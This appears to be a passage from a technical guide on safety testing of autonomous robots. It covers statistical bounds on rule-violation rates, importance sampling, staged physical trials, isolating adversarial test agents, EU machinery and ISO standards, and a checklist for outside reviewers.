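To estimate how often the robot breaks a rule, the developers test it in conditions drawn at random from its expected use, with the usual mix of routes, loads, weather and pedestrians. If the robot breaks a rule in a fraction p of such runs, the probability of no violations in N independent runs is (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.1% and N = 3,000, this is about 5%. So if 3,000 random runs produce no violations, the developers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. After any large number N of runs without a violation, the 95% upper bound on the rate is roughly 3/N.

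| Source of the 3,000 runs | Violations | What they show about the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from expected use | 0 | Below 0.1%, with 95% confidence |
| Random draws from expected use | 1 | Below 0.16%, with 95% confidence |
| An agent seeking violations | 0 | No bound |
| An agent seeking violations | 600 | Above zero, if the conditions can occur |

When an agent chooses the test runs, the absence of collisions puts no upper bound on the collision rate in ordinary use, because the runs may all miss the problem. Suppose the robot reverses into somebody on 1% of ordinary deliveries, but the agent spends all 3,000 runs making a pedestrian step out in front of it. The agent would never find the reversing fault. Conversely, all 600 collisions in the last row might depend on a pedestrian stopping at one exact moment, which could happen once in ten years.

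Random runs also have to be independent, so running 30 stored scenes 100 times each doesn't count as 3,000 runs. The robot has to stay the same throughout, so a repair restarts the count. If the runs take place in a simulator, the result bounds only the failure rate in that simulator.

A bound of 0.1% may also be too weak. At 200 deliveries a day, it allows a violation every five days, which might be tolerable if the robot brushes a hedge but not if it hits a child. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million clean runs, or more than eight years of continuous driving at 90 seconds per delivery. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles, and by the 3/N rule about 300 million miles for 95%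 confidence.

Kim and colleagues divide evidence for the safety of robotic manipulation into formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence. The 3,000 random runs are statistical evidence. A list of violations that the developers found and repaired is empirical evidence, and it doesn't give a violation rate, however long it is.

### Recovering a rate from hard cases

Importance sampling makes it possible to estimate a rate from deliberately difficult tests. The developers test dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use, then give each run a weight that corrects for this:

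weight = probability of the conditions in use / probability of the conditions in the test

The estimated rate is the sum of the weights of the runs with a violation, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose somebody stands behind the campus robot on 0.2% of deliveries as it reverses. In 1,000 random runs, this would happen only about twice. The developers therefore put a person there in half of the runs:

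| Condition | Share in use | Share in test | Weight | Runs | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person behind the robot | 0.2% | 50% | 0.004 | 500 | 100 |
| Nobody behind the robot | 99.8% | 50% | 1.996 | 500 | 0 |

The robot hit someone in 10% of the test runs, but the estimated rate in use is (100 × 0.004) / 1,000 = 0.04%, or one delivery in 2,500. If that is the true rate, 1,000 random runs would include no collisions about two-thirds of the time.

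The estimate is much more reliable for the known hazard than for everything else. A single collision in the second row would have added 0.2 percentage points to the 0.04% total, raising it sixfold. The 500 collision-free runs in that row show only that the collision rate with nobody behind the robot is below about 0.6%, which is far higher than 0.04%. The developers would need many more ordinary runs before quoting 0.04% as the robot's overall rate.

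Every condition in which the robot can fail must also have some chance of occurring in the test. A trained agent that always makes the same moves doesn't meet this requirement, and reweighting its runs can't account for runs it never tries. Developers can reweight the runs only if the agent chooses its moves at random and the developers know both the probability of each choice and how often people make the same choice.

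Uesato and colleagues use their network, which predicts failures from the starting conditions, to decide which conditions to test more often. They show that the most precise estimate comes from testing each condition in proportion to its frequency in use multiplied by the square root of its failure probability. A condition with a 1% chance of failure should therefore get ten times as many runs as an equally common one with a 0.01% chance.

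Uesato and colleagues then counted the runs needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence. For simulated driving, their method needed 750 runs, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the simulated humanoid, it needed 15,000 runs, compared with 510,000. If the network underestimates the danger of some conditions, the method will often underestimate the failure rate too. They suggest running random tests in parallel and using the estimate from those tests if they find at least several failures, which at worst doubles the number of runs.

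The same method can help developers choose which version of a policy to install. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid's policy, saved at different points in training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the results couldn't be used to rank those 36. The version chosen with the guided method was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with random tests. Reliability went up and down during training, so the last version isn't necessarily the safest.

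However, importance sampling does not correct the simulator's errors, because the weights adjust only for how the test cases were chosen. If the real robot would hit the person behind it in 60% of cases instead of the simulated 20%, the true rate is 0.12%, three times the estimate. A wrong guess about how often people stand there has a similar effect. In Peng and colleagues' crowded-table tests, any weighted estimate would have been zero, because rule violations occurred only on the physical arm.

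### Testing the physical robot in stages

Physical tests should therefore start where a mistake can't hurt anyone. The sequence below is based on reasoning rather than on an experiment comparing it with alternatives, and its thresholds are examples.

| Stage | What the robot does | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Repeats stored violations near dummies and sacrificial objects, first at 0.3 m/s and then faster | The emergency stop fails once, or the robot needs over 10% more distance to stop than in simulation |
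| Supervised operation | Makes ordinary deliveries while a supervisor holds a stop button | The robot touches a person, or the supervisor has to prevent it |
| Wider use | Delivers alone, at first on one route | Someone gets hurt, near misses become more common than under supervision, or the software or surroundings change |

The developers should set these conditions before they begin, because people are tempted to explain away a bad result after months of work. After a stop, they find the cause, fix it and return to the replay stage.

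If a violation came from disturbing the robot's surroundings, the engineers can pull a dummy along the recorded path while the task policy drives the robot. If an agent controlled the robot, they can send its recorded commands through the ordinary motor controller, with the speed cap and emergency stop on. They should also replay some conditions that looked safe in simulation.

Testing at low speed protects the equipment but can hide collisions that would happen at full speed. At 0.3 m/s, the robot has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy it has at its capped speed of 1.2 m/s. On wet leaves that reduce its braking to 0.8 m/s², it stops within 12 cm, well short of a dummy 1 m ahead. At 1.2 m/s on the same leaves, it needs 1.14 m and hits the dummy. The engineers should therefore measure braking and delay during the slow runs, calculate the stopping distance at full speed, and raise the speed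 in steps only while the calculated distance leaves enough room.

If the robot may touch people, the team also needs to measure the force and pressure of that contact. ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) describes how to do this with calibrated instruments for different types and locations of contact. The tests need to use the robot's real gripper and load. According to a US technical report summarised by StandICT.eu, nobody should consider a force-limited robot safe "out of the box", because the robot is only one component of an application.

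A supervisor can't prevent every accident either. If the supervisor takes one second to react, the robot has already traveled 1.2 m, so the button doesn't help when a person steps out 1 m ahead. The emergency stop has to pass the replay stage first. The developers should also count each intervention as a violation unless they can show that the robot would have stopped by itself, because otherwise a dangerous robot looks safe when its supervisor is alert.

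Counted this way, 3,000 deliveries without a violation would put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the physical violation rate, if those deliveries are representative of later use. At 90 seconds each, they take 75 hours of driving. Even a robot with a true rate of 0.01% has a 26% chance of at least one violation in 3,000 deliveries, so the schedule should allow time for a second attempt.

### Keeping the violation-seeking agent off the robot

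A violation-seeking agent is usually stored as a file of network weights. If it began as a copy of the task policy and sends the same kinds of commands, it may run on the real robot without changes. An engineer who picks the wrong file could then install a controller that has learned to hit people.

Developers can store the two kinds of policy in separate places and have the robot accept only digitally signed files. The people who run the search shouldn't hold the signing key. If the agent also requires an input that only the simulator provides, such as the state of the safety monitor, its file won't run on the robot. Once the engineers have the recorded runs, the training code and the random seeds, they can delete the agent's weights unless a reviewer needs them. If a guard uses an adversary's cost estimates, as in the work of Rahman and colleagues, the robot needs only the network that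 estimates cost, not the one that chooses actions.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), contains some requirements that would help to trace a mistake. A machine must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely and must collect evidence of changes to its software. A log must also record the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on sale, and remain available for five years after each upload. These rules don't mention violation-seeking agents. The signature check is still necessary because a log reveals a wrong file only after someone has installed it.

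### What current rules require

ISO 12100 is the general international standard for assessing and reducing the risks of machines. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, it requires a thorough hazard analysis before commissioning, for which analysts often rely on expert judgement and checklists. The paper presents simulation as an alternative for systems too complex for those methods, but does not claim that the standard requires it.

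The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to make a similar assessment from 20 January 2027. They must define the machine's intended use and foreseeable misuse, identify the hazards, estimate the severity and probability of injury, and remove or reduce the risks. A violation search can help identify hazards, including those from misuse that results from predictable human behaviour. Children jumping in front of the robot for fun would probably count as such misuse. The search can't estimate the probability of injury, so manufacturers also need random runs, importance sampling or records from real use.

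The manufacturer's technical file must include the results of tests checking whether the machine meets the requirements. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, it must also describe, where appropriate, how the manufacturer developed, tested and validated the system. Simulated runs could be reported under either provision, but neither mentions simulation or requires an agent that searches for violations.

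Learned guards may face a stricter assessment. The regulation has a special procedure for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, but its list of definitions doesn't explain the phrase. It is unclear whether the procedure covers a guard like the one in *RedVLA*, which learns from recorded runs before deployment, if its weights stay fixed afterwards. Developers should settle this with an assessor before relying on such a guard in their safety case.

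The rules for AI in machines are also changing. In July 2026, the European Union moved the main technical requirements from its AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission still has to write them, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the regulation's existing safety requirements apply in full in the meantime, although it has no harmonised standards for AI yet. (A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard benefits from a presumption that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.)

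The July 2026 law also lets member states permit tests of high-risk AI in machinery under real conditions, if they first adopt a framework for such tests and notify the Commission. Developers should therefore check national rules before the supervised stage. The Machinery Regulation exempts machines built specifically for research and used temporarily in laboratories, but that exemption wouldn't cover a robot making deliveries on a campus.

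Industrial robots have a more specific standard, ISO 10218, which ISO (2025) revised in two parts. Part 1 covers the robot itself. Part 2 covers the whole application and includes a risk assessment for contact between its moving parts and operators (ISO, 2025). According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, Part 2 also sets limits on contact force and pressure, and distinguishes between clamping a person and pushing them. The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because developers can validate only an application, not a robot alone, as collaborative. Staying below a force limit in simulation with an empty gripper is therefore weak evidence that the same arm is safe when holding a knife.

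Part 1 of ISO 10218 has mandatory annexes on measuring stopping time and distance, and on measuring maximum force for robots in a class with lighter control requirements. None of its clauses or annexes has simulation in its title. Simulation can help developers choose which contacts to measure, but a simulated force is a poor substitute for a measured one. ISO 10218 doesn't apply to the campus robot because it excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can reach. Its tests may still be useful for that robot, but passing them wouldn't make the robot compliant with a standard for public spaces.

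Humanoid robots need different rules for stopping because many of them fall over without power. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. The Machinery Regulation already requires that machines be stable enough not to fall during use and that an emergency stop not create additional risks. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the power to the motors concerned. If it needs power to stay still, it can use an operational stop instead, but it must then monitor and maintain the stopped condition. Searching for pushes that topple a simulated humanoid during a stop could help developers design the stop function, though the regulation doesn't require such a search.

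### A list for an outside reviewer

A reviewer who wasn't involved in the search can ask the developers for the following:

- Constraints: the exact rule for each hazard, its thresholds, and the hazards that have no rule. Someone should also have watched a sample of the runs that the monitor classed as safe.
- Rewards: the full formula for each agent, including bonuses, penalties and the conditions that end a run, with an explanation of which behaviour earns the most.
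- Search budget: the number of runs, random seeds and hours of computing, the rule for stopping, and how often the same search found a planted flaw.
- Baseline: what random testing or a simpler search found with the same computing time. Any claimed failure rate should come with the source of the runs and, for importance sampling, the weights.
- Unresolved finds: every violation that the developers haven't repaired or explained, including those they blame on the simulator, with the evidence for that judgement.
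- Hardware agreement: matched simulated and physical runs, with separate counts for violations and completed tasks. Some of the runs should use conditions that looked safe in simulation.
- Results after repair: replays of all old violations, a new search on the complete robot with its guards switched on, and its performance on ordinary tasks before and after the changes.
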